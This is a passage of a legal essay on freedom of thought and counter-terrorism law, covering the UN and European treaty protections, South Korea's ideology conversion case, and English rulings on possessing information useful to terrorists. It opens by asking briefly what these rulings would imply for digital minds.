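# Counter-extremism programmes and freedom of thought: what human rights rulings imply for digital minds

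## What human rights law protects when it protects thought

Freedom of thought is the right to think, believe and imagine whatever one likes without interference from the state. The main human rights treaties protect it alongside freedom of conscience and religion, and formally it is among the strongest rights a person has. Courts rarely rule on it, but in Britain it has become part of a long argument about counter-terrorism, because critics say that several measures meant to prevent attacks interfere with what people think and read before they have harmed anyone.

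Three measures draw most of the criticism. The Prevent duty requires schools, universities, health services and other bodies to have due regard to preventing people from being drawn into terrorism. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime, without a reasonable excuse, to collect, possess or (since 2019) view information useful to terrorists. In a radicalisation-risk assessment, an assessor uses a structured set of factors to judge whether a person may engage in terrorism.

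The same argument could arise over digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. It is unsettled whether any exist or could hold rights. The operator of one might be able to inspect its reasoning far more directly than the police can inspect a person's. A state or company might then search that reasoning for thoughts that could help bring about serious harm but that the mind has neither communicated nor acted on, and might punish or alter the mind. If a digital mind could hold rights, which of these actions would the human rights rulings on counter-extremism measures permit, and which would they forbid?

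### The inner and the outer sphere

Lawyers distinguish the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought, conscience and belief, from the forum externum, the outward expression or practice of thought and belief. Rights in the inner sphere are absolute, so no public purpose, even an emergency, can justify limiting them. Rights in the outer sphere are qualified, which means the state may limit them by law for a legitimate aim if the limit is necessary and proportionate.

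The division comes from Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966). By 2024, 174 countries had ratified the covenant, according to *ICCPR Article 18*, a teaching outline from Brigham Young University. Article 18 gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, along with freedom to manifest a religion or belief in worship, observance, practice and teaching. It forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a belief, and it lets states limit only manifestation. Under Article 4, no state may derogate from Article 18 (in effect, suspend it), even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

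The standard reading of these clauses is *General comment No. 22* (1993) by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. The Committee said the right covers thoughts on all matters, not only religious ones, and does not permit "any limitations whatsoever". It added that nobody may compel a person to reveal their thoughts. The Committee's definition of coercion includes not only threats of force or prison but also policies that restrict access to education, medical care or employment. Such policies breach Article 18 if they are intended to make people give up their beliefs or have that effect, which is relevant to counter-extremism programmes that work through schools and hospitals. The same protection applies to people with non-religious beliefs.

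Article 19 of the Covenant covers opinion and expression. Here too, the state may not restrict the holding of an opinion, but it may restrict expression on several grounds, including national security. Expression includes seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that binds the United Kingdom. Article 9 of the Convention closely resembles Article 18. The Court's *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), a summary of the case law by its registry, distinguishes an absolute right to hold a belief from a qualified right to manifest it. The state may not dictate what a person believes or use coercion to change it. In *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), the Court found that state representatives interfered with a highly vulnerable woman's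 Article 9 rights by putting psychological pressure on her to abandon her beliefs. The Court's *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025) explains that Article 10, which covers expression, includes the freedom to hold opinions and to receive information.

The two treaties differ in places. Under the Convention, Article 9 protects a conviction only if it reaches a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. Pacifism and veganism have met this test, but Pastafarianism, the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, has not. A stray violent fantasy would probably fail too, although the Covenant's phrase about thoughts on all matters seems broad enough to cover it. The Convention also allows a state to derogate from Article 9 in an emergency. However, a derogation must be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law, so a state that has ratified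 the Covenant must still respect Article 18.

Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, disputed the usual view that Article 9 and its case law set an absolutely protected inner forum clearly apart from, and above, an outer forum with qualified protection. Most lawyers still start from this two-part scheme.

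### When the state may limit a right

A court that reviews a limit on a qualified right works through a fixed sequence, and the state has to succeed at every stage.

A restriction must first have a basis in law. People must be able to find the rule and foresee its consequences, and there must be safeguards against abuse. A minister's preference or an unpublished instruction to the police is not enough.

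The state must then show a legitimate aim from the closed list in the relevant article. The lists differ in ways that matter for terrorism. Article 10 includes national security and the prevention of crime. Article 9 includes public safety and public order but deliberately omits national security. In *Nolan and K. v. Russia* (2009), the Court tied this omission to the principle that the state cannot dictate what a person believes. The Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant's clause on manifesting belief in the same way. A government therefore cannot justify stopping a religious practice on national security grounds alone.

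The measure must also be necessary. According to the European Court of Human Rights, this means it must answer a "pressing social need", and it is not enough for officials to find it useful or desirable. Finally, the measure must be proportionate. The court compares it with its purpose and considers whether less intrusive means could achieve the same purpose. A law that closed every religious bookshop in a city because one had sold bomb manuals would have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, but it would fail the proportionality test.

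The right to hold a belief is absolute. The limitation clause in Article 9 covers only the manifestation of belief, so it gives courts no basis for allowing limits on belief itself. Once judges find that the state has coerced someone's belief, the state cannot justify the coercion by the size of the threat, however well documented.

The dispute then becomes whether the measure touched the inner sphere at all. In *Kalaç v. Turkey* (1997), Turkey had forced a military judge to retire on the ground that his behaviour and actions showed he had adopted unlawful fundamentalist opinions. The Court held that Article 9 did not protect him because the measure was based on his conduct, which had breached military discipline and the principle of secularism, and not on his opinions. It has also refused Article 9 protection to people whom national courts had convicted of belonging to terrorist organisations.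 A government therefore has a good chance of never having to defend a limit on thought if it describes its target as behaviour.

Judges can also use other rights, and they generally prefer to. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report to the UN General Assembly, found that the Human Rights Committee had, with one possible exception, decided complaints about freedom of thought under other provisions. One alternative is the right to privacy. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and it covers much of how the state gathers and keeps information about a person. It is a qualified right, so a finding that officials violated it may mean only that they collected too much information or kept it too long.

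Human rights law also requires legal certainty. People must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and no court may convict someone for an act that was not a crime when they committed it. A ruling that a statute is too vague concerns its drafting, so a clearer statute might lawfully forbid the same thing.

### What binds whom

A ruling's legal force depends on who made it. A British court's judgment binds the parties, and higher courts' decisions bind lower courts as precedent. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges can hold a public body's decision unlawful, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. At most, they can declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave the remedy to ministers and Parliament.

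A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the state that was party to the case. The Court's *Guide on Article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains that the state must end the breach, repair its consequences and, where necessary, change its law or practice to prevent a repetition. The state may in principle choose how to do this, and the Committee of Ministers, a body of representatives of the member governments, supervises the result. A judgment against France thus places no direct obligation on Britain, but British judges must take it into account, and British ministers can infer from it how the Court is likely to treat a similar British law.

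The Covenant is a binding treaty too, but the Human Rights Committee is not a court. Its findings on individual complaints, called "views", carry weight because they are interpretations of the Covenant by the body it set up, but governments can and do decline to follow them. The same is true of the Committee's general comments. People can complain to the Committee only about states that have joined a separate protocol, which the United Kingdom has not done. Reports by special rapporteurs, independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints, carry less legal weight than the Committee's views. A rapporteur's conclusion that a British law violates freedom of thought does not change the law.

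Companies are not parties to these treaties. Human rights law applies to them mostly through the state, which sometimes has a duty to protect people from private interference. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised such duties under Article 10, for instance in relations between employers and employees.

### Acts and states of mind

Criminal law also distinguishes thought from action. Most serious offences require both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). In English law, murder requires a killing and an intention to kill or cause serious harm. Someone who forms that intention but does not act on it commits no crime. According to Shaheed, it is widely accepted in human rights law that freedom of thought rules out punishment for mere thoughts, including unexecuted intentions.

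Courts can still consider a defendant's thoughts when judging an act. Juries do this every day, because state of mind separates murder from an accident. The treaties protect people from being punished for a thought when there was no act.

The difficulty is that the act may be very small. An English court can convict someone of an attempt only if he has done something more than merely preparatory to the crime. A precursor offence, such as possessing a manual, is committed before any attempt at an attack. There is a clear case for such offences, since police who wait for the attempt may arrive after the explosion. The objection is that the slighter the act, the more the blame has to rest on what the authorities suppose the person was thinking, or on what somebody else might do with the same information. Shaheed raised this worry about laws of this kind, including section 58, because they let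 prosecutors proceed without proving an act as grave as the crime they fear.

### One man, four steps

A man might imagine an attack on a railway station, write the idea in a notebook, download a bomb-making manual and then buy materials.

As long as he only imagines it, his thoughts are within the forum internum. He has broken no law, and under the Covenant the state could not punish him for his thoughts or make him disclose them, even in an emergency. His position under the Convention is a little less certain, because beliefs must meet a threshold to be protected by Article 9.

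The notebook is harder to classify. Some scholars argue that a diary, or even a search history, is part of a person's thinking and not an expression of it, which would give it absolute protection. Shaheed reported this argument without adopting it, noting that it would complicate the work of the justice system and that privacy already gives qualified protection. As the law stands, police with a proper warrant can seize the notebook and read it. Writing down a fantasy or a page of rage is not generally an offence, but section 58 covers making a record of useful information, so writing a page of working instructions could be. A college tutor who saw either page might refer him to Prevent, and an assessor might then try to judge from the first two steps whether he would ever reach the fourth.

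On almost any view, he leaves the inner sphere when he downloads the material. He is now receiving information, which Article 10 of the Convention and Article 19 of the Covenant protect as a qualified right, so the state may restrict it if the restriction passes the test. Section 58 applies at this point, and prosecutors need not prove that he meant to attack anyone. Most of the litigation over thought and terrorism offences concerns this step, because downloading is an act but is very close to reading.

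Buying the materials is ordinary conduct, and neither freedom of thought nor freedom of expression gives him much protection. The purchase alone may prove little, since gardeners also buy fertiliser. His purpose makes it criminal, because section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for carrying out an intention to commit acts of terrorism. The prosecution will want to use the notebook as evidence of that intention.

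## South Korea's ideology conversion system before the Human Rights Committee, to 2003

The Human Rights Committee may have ruled on freedom of thought itself only once, in a complaint by Yong-Joo Kang, a South Korean political prisoner. The Committee usually decides such complaints under other rights, and Shaheed had this case in mind as the possible exception. It concerned a prison system designed to change inmates' political opinions, so it is an obvious precedent for anyone who objects to deradicalisation programmes.

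### Kang's conviction

*Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee's views on communication 878/1999, sets out Kang's account of the facts and the government's reply. Kang opposed the military regime that ruled South Korea in the 1980s. In 1984 he handed out pamphlets criticising it and visited North Korea without authorisation, which was a crime. The following year he distributed dissident publications on politics, history and economics. The Agency for National Security Planning arrested him without a warrant on 1 July 1985 and held him incommunicado. By his account, it tortured him over 36 days and he confessed to joining North Korea's ruling party and taking instructions for espionage. The government said he confessed freely.

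In January 1986 a Seoul court relied on the confessions to convict Kang under the National Security Law, which an unelected legislature had enacted after the military coup of 1980. The law punished espionage and membership of an "anti-State organization". The court treated Kang's meetings with other critics of the regime as crimes and his distribution of publications as espionage. Under Supreme Court case law, even common knowledge could be a state secret if it might benefit an anti-State organisation and damage South Korea. The court sentenced Kang to life in prison, and two higher courts dismissed his appeals.

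A 1993 presidential decree cut Kang's sentence to 20 years. He left prison on 25 February 1999 under a general amnesty, after more than thirteen and a half years in custody. He said the amnesty legally only suspended his punishment, so the authorities could have detained him again.

### What conversion required and what refusal cost

The "ideology conversion system" was based on a 1980 prison law. Officials classified Kang as a communist "confident criminal", a term that seems to have meant a prisoner who refused conversion. Under the parole rules for National Security Law prisoners, the parole committee had to examine whether a prisoner had "converted" his thought, and it could ask him for a written statement of conversion. Kang therefore had to renounce communism, a belief he denied holding.

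He refused, and said he spent 13 years in solitary confinement as a result. His classification also barred him from the better treatment other prisoners could earn, and he had no prospect of parole unless he converted. A 1991 regulation replaced the label with one for prisoners who had shown no repentance after trying to destroy the "free and democratic basic order", but his position changed little.

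UN bodies had objected to the system well before they heard Kang's complaint. The Committee said in 1992 that the degree of coercion in the re-education could infringe freedom of conscience. The special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression visited in June 1995 and urged the government to stop asking prisoners to renounce political opinions it found repugnant (Hussain 1995, *Mission to the Republic of Korea*).

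In mid-1998 the government replaced conversion with an "oath of law-abidance", in which prisoners promised to obey the law. The Committee criticised the oath in 1999, observing that officials demanded it mainly from National Security Law prisoners and that the law they had to promise to obey was itself incompatible with the Covenant. The oath appeared to demand much less than conversion, since a person can promise to obey a law while thinking it wicked, but for someone convicted over dissident pamphlets it came close to a promise to stop dissenting.

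When the Committee called for the abolition of the oath as a condition of release, the Republic of Korea (2000) replied that the oath was not in fact a condition. It said that officials used the oath only as a "reference", and that 49 National Security Law offenders who had refused to sign it had been released in the August 1999 amnesty. This is fair evidence that prisoners could be released without signing, but weaker evidence about how they were treated in prison. According to a Korean law article, *Restrictions of Prisoners' Constitutional Rights in Relation to the Control Mechanism of Prison*, political offenders who refused the oath stayed on the lowest level of privileges throughout their imprisonment.

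### The security argument

South Korea had a serious security argument. North Korea had invaded in June 1950 and started a three-year war, and half a century later hostile forces still stood across the ceasefire line. In October 1999 the government told the UN Human Rights Committee that a divided nation could not simply abolish its National Security Law. In Kang's case, it said he was a North Korean agent who had leaked secrets, sought to overthrow the government and plotted to destroy the American Cultural Center in Kwangju. It also said that courts had convicted him after fair and open trials. Kang denied the plot. He accepted that free expression does not cover espionage, but said the "secrets" in his case were public knowledge.

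If the government was right about him, there is a reasonable argument for conversion. Someone who spied for a hostile state because of his beliefs is presumably more likely to do it again if he still holds them. A parole board therefore has good reason to ask whether a prisoner still holds such beliefs, and a government has good reason to prefer that he give them up.

In January 1999, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that the surveillance of released security offenders did not conflict with the Covenant's protection of thought and opinion, given the threat from North Korea. The Republic of Korea's *Third periodic report* (2005) reproduces the ruling. The court described surveillance as a preventive measure rather than a punishment for past crimes. It said the measure was meant to educate and reform former prisoners and so reduce the risk of further crimes, and that they could challenge it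 if officials used it unlawfully.

However, the government did not use this argument to defend conversion before the Committee. Its security arguments concerned Kang's conviction. It said that it had already abolished the conversion system and that the oath merely asked people to obey the law. The Committee therefore never had to answer a detailed argument that changing a spy's beliefs was necessary for national security.

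### The Constitutional Court

Kang and 41 other long-term prisoners had first challenged conversion in South Korea's Constitutional Court, which they petitioned in February 1992. The Court accepted that the alleged violations were continuing but dismissed the petition because the prisoners had missed a deadline of 180 days from the start of the 1991 regulation.

South Korea's Constitutional Court considered the oath in a 2002 case, which *An analysis on the Judicial Inclination of the Third Korean Constitutional Court* (2010), a Korean survey of the Court's decisions, lists under freedom of conscience. The Court evidently upheld the oath, because another Korean article, *A Constitutional Theoretical Reflection on the Right to Silence and Coerced Apology*, reads the case as a hint that the constitution may not protect people who refuse to make a statement the state demands.

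The reasoning probably depended on the prisoner's ability to refuse the oath. A later judgment of the Supreme Court of Korea cites a Constitutional Court decision of 25 April 2002, very likely this one, for the principle that the law can infringe freedom of conscience when a person's ethical conviction unavoidably conflicts with a legal demand. A prisoner who objected to the oath could avoid the conflict by refusing to sign and accepting worse conditions and a later release.

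### What the Committee decided

The Committee adopted its views on 15 July 2003. Twelve members took part, and the published text contains no separate opinion. The Committee could not examine the espionage conviction or the alleged torture, because both came before July 1990, when the complaints procedure took effect for South Korea. The case therefore concerns only how the state treated Kang in prison, not when a state may punish someone for gathering or spreading information.

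In a single paragraph, the UN Human Rights Committee found that the conversion system was coercive and that the oath that replaced it remained so. The authorities applied it in a discriminatory way and tried to change prisoners' political opinions by offering better treatment and a better chance of parole. South Korea had not shown that this was necessary for any of the purposes for which Articles 18 and 19 allow restrictions. The Committee concluded that the system restricted expression and the manifestation of belief on the basis of political opinion. It found violations of Article 18(1), on thought and belief, and Article 19(1), on opinion, both in conjunction with Article 26, which forbids discrimination.

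The Committee's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the absolute protection in its own general comment of ten years earlier. It asked whether the state had justified the system, as if the right were qualified, and described the harm as a restriction on expression and manifestation of belief. It then found a violation of Article 19(1), which covers only the holding of opinions. It made no finding under Article 18(2), the ban on coercion, although Kang had also relied on that article and the Committee had just called the system coercive. Shaheed's phrase "possible exception" therefore seems about right.

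It is also unclear which part of the system was wrong, because the Committee objected in one short passage to the attempt to change opinions, the use of privileges and parole for that purpose, and the selective treatment of political offenders. Its decision did not depend on whether communism was true or dangerous, or whether Kang believed in it. Discrimination is the clearest ground in the formal finding, since the Committee tied both violations to Article 26. A government could therefore argue that the case does not rule out a conversion programme for all prisoners, whatever their politics, but that reading is strained because the Committee described the system as coercive by nature and treated its discriminatory use as a further fault.

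The finding on solitary confinement is much clearer. The Committee held that such a long period, more than eight years of it after July 1990, needed "the most serious and detailed justification". Kang's presumed political opinion, apparently the only reason for the confinement, did not meet that standard. It violated Article 10(1), which protects prisoners' dignity, and Article 10(3), which makes reform and social rehabilitation the essential aim of imprisonment. A state must therefore try to reform its prisoners, but it may not isolate a man for years because of what it supposes he thinks. Shaheed later argued similarly that a state can violate freedom of thought by punishing people for thoughts it attributes to them, even if it is wrong about what they think.

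### What South Korea did next

The government abolished the oath on 30 July 2003, fifteen days after the Committee adopted its views. National Security Law prisoners then went through the same parole review as other prisoners. The Republic of Korea later presented this as compliance with the Committee's recommendation. The abolition came so quickly that the views can hardly have been its only cause. The Committee had been asking for abolition since 1999, and Roh Moo-hyun, a human rights lawyer, had become president in February 2003.

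Kang himself may have gained less. The Committee had said that South Korea owed him compensation. *Republic of Korea*, a compilation of the Committee's follow-up records, includes the government's reply of October 2003, which said that Kang could apply to a state compensation board or sue. The government also disputed the central fact about his imprisonment, saying that he had been in "single" and not "solitary" confinement and was treated the same as prisoners in shared cells. It said that it had abolished the oath for fear that it infringed freedom of conscience and expression, a striking concession given that the country's Constitutional Court had let the oath stand a year earlier.

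The offer of a lawsuit was weaker than it sounds. In March 1999 the Supreme Court had rejected a claim by another successful complainant, Jong-kyu Sohn, because the Covenant gives individuals no direct right to compensation from the state. They have to sue under domestic law, and the lower courts had already rejected Sohn's claim because his arrest and conviction were lawful under Korean law. Kang could expect to meet the same objection.

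### The rule the case supports

On a narrow reading, the case supports the rule that a state violates the Covenant if it singles out prisoners for their political opinions and uses prison conditions and parole to press them to change those opinions. The same reasoning would easily apply to compulsory re-education of the kind China has practised in Xinjiang. The decision, like the Committee's other views, would not bind a British court.

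Organisers of a programme presented as voluntary support have a good argument that it falls outside this rule. If people can refuse without losing anything, the state is not pressuring them. Mentoring and discussion look like persuasion, and according to Shaheed, the Covenant's drafters did not mean the ban on coercion to cover moral or intellectual persuasion. The organisers can also say that they select people for signs of risk, not for their opinions, which would answer the charge of discrimination. Britain's Channel panels, which offer support only to people who consent, can use all these arguments.

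South Korea made a version of the first argument, telling the Committee that the oath involved no compulsion and that prisoners had been released without signing it. The Committee rejected this argument, looking instead at the oath's purpose and at what prisoners stood to gain by signing. Shaheed cites the case as authority that threats of violence or penal sanction are coercive, but the Committee wrote of inducements. The difference is slight in a prison, because if other inmates can earn parole without discussing their politics, withholding it from an inmate who refuses to convert is effectively a penalty.

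Anyone using Kang's case to challenge a voluntary programme would therefore have to show that refusal carries a real penalty, such as losing a job or a school place. Shaheed suggests asking whether consent was free and informed, and whether the person seeking it holds much more power than the person giving it. A teenager who agrees to mentoring because he thinks his college will otherwise exclude him has a plausible complaint. If he could have refused without consequence, Kang's case offers very little support for his complaint.

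## Possessing information useful to terrorists, 2000 to 2011

The Human Rights Committee could not examine Kang's conviction for gathering and spreading information, but British courts have dealt many times with a related offence, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Between 2008 and 2011, the English courts and then the European Court of Human Rights worked out what the offence requires and what can excuse it. They focused mainly on statutory interpretation and legal certainty, and barely discussed freedom of thought.

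### Sections 57 and 58

The offence came from Northern Ireland, where a version of it existed by 1978. As Parliament first passed it, section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* made it a crime to gather or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to somebody carrying out or preparing a terrorist act, or to possess a document or record containing such information. A photograph or a computer file counts as a record. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

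Terrorism here means using or threatening serious violence, serious damage to property or similar action to advance a political, religious or ideological cause. The action must also aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, unless it involves firearms or explosives. The words "of a kind" in section 58 refer to the type of information. Prosecutors need not show that any terrorist existed, or that the information was ever likely to reach someone who would use it.

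A defendant has a defence if he had "a reasonable excuse for his action or possession". The section's wording requires him to prove this, but under section 118 of the same Act he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt.

Section 57 is a separate offence with a higher maximum sentence, 15 years by 2008. It covers possessing any article, even an ordinary one, in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The defendant has a defence if he had no such purpose. A kitchen timer might lead to a charge under section 57 if its owner also had detonators and a target list, but not under section 58, because it contains no information.

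A document can fall under either section 57 or section 58. In *R v Zafar* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the section 57 convictions of several men who had stored extremist literature on computer discs, because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must be sure the men intended to use the material to incite one another to fight in Afghanistan. Index on Censorship welcomed the February 2008 rulings for breaking an assumed link between extremism and terrorism. The rulings also made section 58 more attractive to prosecutors who had a document but could not prove what the defendant planned to do with it.

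### What kind of information

The Court of Appeal decided *R v K* on the same day as *Zafar*. Prosecutors had charged K under section 58 with possessing three texts. One was al-Qaeda's training manual and another, *Zaad-e-Mujahid*, was about organising and training jihad movements. The third, *The Absent Obligation*, argued that Muslims must work to establish an Islamic state. K's barrister said that section 58 breached the rule on legal certainty in Article 7 of the European Convention because it was too vague for anyone to know how to obey it. He also said that Parliament had never meant the section to cover theology or propaganda.

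In *K v R* (2008), the prosecution's barrister told the Court of Appeal that section 58 would cover a London street atlas if its owner intended to give it to a terrorist who needed directions to a target. The judges then asked about a man who had bomb-making instructions because he wanted to rob a bank. The barrister had no ready answer, though he thought that only a lawful purpose could be a reasonable excuse.

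Lord Phillips, the Lord Chief Justice, rejected the argument about the atlas. The information must be likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist and must by its nature be "information that calls for an explanation". Prosecutors can use other evidence to show what a document contains, such as the meaning of a code, but they cannot use a defendant's intentions to make an innocuous document criminal. A text that merely encourages terrorism falls outside the section. Lord Phillips said that any purpose other than assisting terrorism, even a criminal one, would count as a reasonable excuse. On this reading the law was certain enough, so the prosecution of K could continue.

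The exclusion of propaganda is probably the most important protection for thought in the case law on section 58, although the court reached it by comparing two statutes. A person can own a shelf of books praising terrorism, and agree with all of them, without committing this offence. This was still the law 12 years later, when the Home Office proposed a separate offence of possessing the most serious propaganda. *Criminalising the possession of "terrorist propaganda"* (2020), on the UK Human Rights Blog, explained that the Chief Coroner had suggested the offence after the 2017 London Bridge attack because the gap in the law might sometimes stop police from disrupting suspects.

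*R v K* was decided in time to help Samina Malik, who wrote poetry under the name "Lyrical Terrorist". She had worked in a shop at Heathrow and was the first woman convicted under section 58, according to *'Lyrical terrorist' wins appeal* in The Independent. She received a nine-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months, and Statewatch's *Civil liberties* also reported 100 hours of community service. Human rights groups said the jury had convicted her of a thought crime.

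The Court of Appeal quashed Malik's conviction in June 2008. After *K*, nobody could be certain that the jury had relied on material within section 58, according to *R v Samina Hussain Malik* (2008), a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association. The prosecution had put 21 documents before the jury and now accepted that some gave no practical help to terrorists. It did not seek a retrial. But it maintained that other documents fell within section 58, including the al-Qaeda manual and a handbook on poisons, as Christian Today reported in *Lyrical terrorist wins court appeal*.

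Malik's case is therefore a weaker example of thought crime than the slogan suggests. The charge concerned her documents, not her poems, and the court did not hold that she had a right to keep the manuals. The better criticism is that a jury could easily confuse documents that showed an alarming outlook with documents that were useful to terrorists, and that prosecutors had encouraged this by presenting the two together.

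### The prisoner who wanted to upset his guards

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overruled K's generous definition of a reasonable excuse about a year later, in the joined cases of *R v G* and *R v J*.

G was 19 in January 2005, when a court sentenced him to three and a half years' detention for offences unrelated to terrorism. He converted to Islam while detained. During searches of his cells in 2006 and 2007, officers found books and notes on explosives, a diagram of a pipe bomb and his observations on waging jihad in Britain. They also found accurate maps of a Territorial Army centre in Chesterfield, on which he had identified the armoury. G told the police that he had left the material for staff to find because they had been provoking him and he wanted to "wind them up".

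The Court of Appeal's judgment in *G v R* (2008) quotes a psychiatrist who diagnosed G with paranoid schizophrenia, which had gone untreated. G believed that officers stood whispering at his cell door through the night, which the psychiatrist thought was a hallucination. In the psychiatrist's opinion, G would not have produced the material if he had been well.

Prosecutors charged him under section 58 and with preparing terrorist acts under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006. They accepted that a jury could consider his illness and motive on the section 5 charge, because that offence requires an intention to commit or assist terrorism. They said neither could help him on the section 58 charge, and the trial judge agreed. The Court of Appeal had to follow *K* and reversed the judge's ruling, because annoying prison officers is not a terrorist purpose.

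J was Pa Monde Jobe, a Gambian whom police arrested in Birmingham in December 2006. According to 5KBW, the chambers whose barristers prosecuted him, he had several hundred hours of recordings and several thousand pages of religious, political and military material, including the al-Qaeda manual and a text called "39 ways to Serve and Participate in Jihad". As the European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), he said he had been looking into the training he would need to join the Gambian army and had not known that the manual was on a compact disc he owned.

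In March 2009 the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant had control of a record containing information likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist, that he knew he had the record, and that he knew what kind of information it contained. The prosecution need not prove that he had a terrorist purpose. The knowledge requirement protects a man whose friend has hidden a manual in his luggage, and it would have protected Jobe if a jury had believed what he said about the disc.

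The Lords kept *K*'s requirement of practical assistance, and everyday information such as a map or a railway timetable remains outside the offence, but the boundary has proved less firm than this suggests. The LCCSA's *R v Sultan Muhammed* (2010) notes that the Court of Appeal refused that year to exclude advice on avoiding detection from the offence. In *R v Amjad* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over a handwritten list of fitness exercises described as "Mujahid minimum training". Amjad said the list had come from a man at his sports centre. The prosecution could distinguish it from an innocent fitness plan by pointing to its similarity to an online list that websites attributed to a reputed terrorist.

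The Lords' main change was to the reasonable excuse defence. They said *K* had removed "all substance" from the word "reasonable". Under *K*, a man would have a complete defence to a section 58 charge if he had the security plans of the Home Secretary's house because he wanted to steal her jewellery, or because he planned to murder her for purely personal reasons. The Lords thought that Parliament could not have intended this and held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable. Lord Phillips, who had given the judgment in *K*, sat on the panel.

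In the Court of Appeal, the prosecution had also made a practical argument against *K*. Terrorists sometimes use ordinary criminals, and a bomb-making manual kept for a robbery is just as useful to a terrorist.

G's excuse failed this test. His wish to upset the guards explained why he had the plans, but no reasonable jury could have thought it justified having them. His schizophrenia had caused him to act for this bad reason, but according to the law report that Mental Health Law Online reproduces under *R v G; R v J*, the illness could not be a reasonable excuse either. English law excuses a defendant as insane under *M'Naghten's Case* (1843) if a disease of the mind stopped him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. G did not meet that standard, so the law held him responsible for his choice.

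The Solicitors Journal, in *Being unreasonable*, called this part of the law archaic and inhumane. The Court of Appeal had also been inclined to think that a jury should at least hear about the illness, though it did not decide the point. Their unease seems justified, because a psychiatrist's evidence could have helped G answer the more serious allegation, that he was preparing an attack, but not the lesser one, since his intentions were not part of that offence.

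### Self-defence as an excuse

The Lords had not said that a defendant's purpose was always irrelevant, and a year later the Court of Appeal had to decide how far it could matter in the case of AY, who had left Somalia in 1991. He admitted having two explosives handbooks, a video on making a suicide vest and another on improvised bombs. He said he had downloaded them in Sweden, where it was legal to have them, when he believed that the Islamic Courts Union, a Somali movement, needed help to resist unlawful force by Ethiopian troops and their allies. He said that by the time of his arrest he no longer intended to use them.

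The first jury could not agree on a verdict. Before the retrial, the prosecution asked the judge to stop AY from relying on self-defence. It argued that section 58 made his purpose irrelevant and that, in any event, an intention to use the information in combat could never be a reasonable excuse.

In *R v AY* (2010), the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. It is hard for people to explain why they have a document without saying what it is for. A student who needs a manual for a thesis on guerrilla warfare and a bomb-disposal expert who needs it to teach soldiers are both describing a purpose. A judge can withdraw an excuse from the jury only if no reasonable jury could accept it, as in G's case.

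After the decision, the prosecution could still argue that AY had no good excuse. It could try to show that his story was false, that fighting for one side in a civil war is never purely defensive, or that putting instructions for suicide vests into circulation was unreasonable even in self-defence. Three years earlier, in *R v F*, the court had rejected an excuse from a Libyan refugee, who said his documents came from an effort to change an illegal or undemocratic regime. *Regina v F*, a case summary, records that the court thought it circular to excuse a crime by pointing to the commission of the same crime. AY's argument was narrower, and the prosecution had accepted for the purposes of his case that action taken only in self-defence might not be terrorism.

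### One manual, four holders

Suppose the police find the same bomb-making manual on the laptops of a curious student, an academic researcher, a man plotting an attack and a man who likes to shock people. All four know they have it and what sort of instructions it contains. The manual would give practical assistance to a bomber, so it is the kind of document the offence covers under both *K* and *G*.

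Under *K*, only the plotter is guilty. The student wants to satisfy his curiosity, the researcher wants to write an article and the fourth man wants to see how his housemates react, so none of them has the purpose of assisting terrorism. The plotter may say that he was curious too. If he can produce some evidence of this, the prosecution has to prove his terrorist purpose beyond reasonable doubt, which is how the trial judge in J's case understood *K*.

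Under *G*, all four have committed the offence unless they have a reasonable excuse. The researcher should be safe, since the court in *AY* gave an academic example of a possible excuse. Someone without a university post might find it harder to convince a jury. The man who wants to shock is in G's position, and the judge would probably not let the jury consider his excuse.

The student's case is the hardest to predict. In *R v Boutrab* (2005), a Belfast judge had accepted that curiosity alone could be a reasonable excuse, and the Lords' ruling does not clearly prevent a jury from agreeing. But the Lords said that a judge may point the jury to the defendant's age, background, associates and way of life, as well as how he got the information and how long he kept it. Two students who kept the same manual out of curiosity might therefore receive different verdicts because the jury is worried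 by one student's friends.

The plotter is guilty under *G* as well, but much easier to convict. The prosecution can succeed by showing that his story is untrue, without proving his real reason for having the manual. This is the best argument for the Lords' reading, because police may find the manual long before they can prove a plan. The burden falls mainly on the student and the man who wants to shock.

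### Jobe's application to Strasbourg

Jobe pleaded guilty on 1 February 2008, after the judge told him he would receive at most four years. *K* came out 12 days later and seemed to give him a defence, so he withdrew his plea. Once the Lords had overruled *K*, he again faced a trial without knowing whether a jury would find his explanations reasonable. A second judge indicated a maximum of four and a half years, which meant almost immediate release because he had been in custody for so long. He pleaded guilty again and received three years and nine months. By 15 May 2009, Britain had deported him back to Gambia.

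His application to the European Court of Human Rights relied on Article 7 (legal certainty) and Article 10 (freedom of expression). He did not rely on Article 9, so the Court did not consider freedom of thought. He argued that different juries could take different views of the same excuse and that, because juries give no reasons, the law would never become clearer. He also argued that his conviction interfered disproportionately with his freedom of expression. He cited the United States Supreme Court to support his view that prosecutors' discretion could not remedy a law that was too broad.

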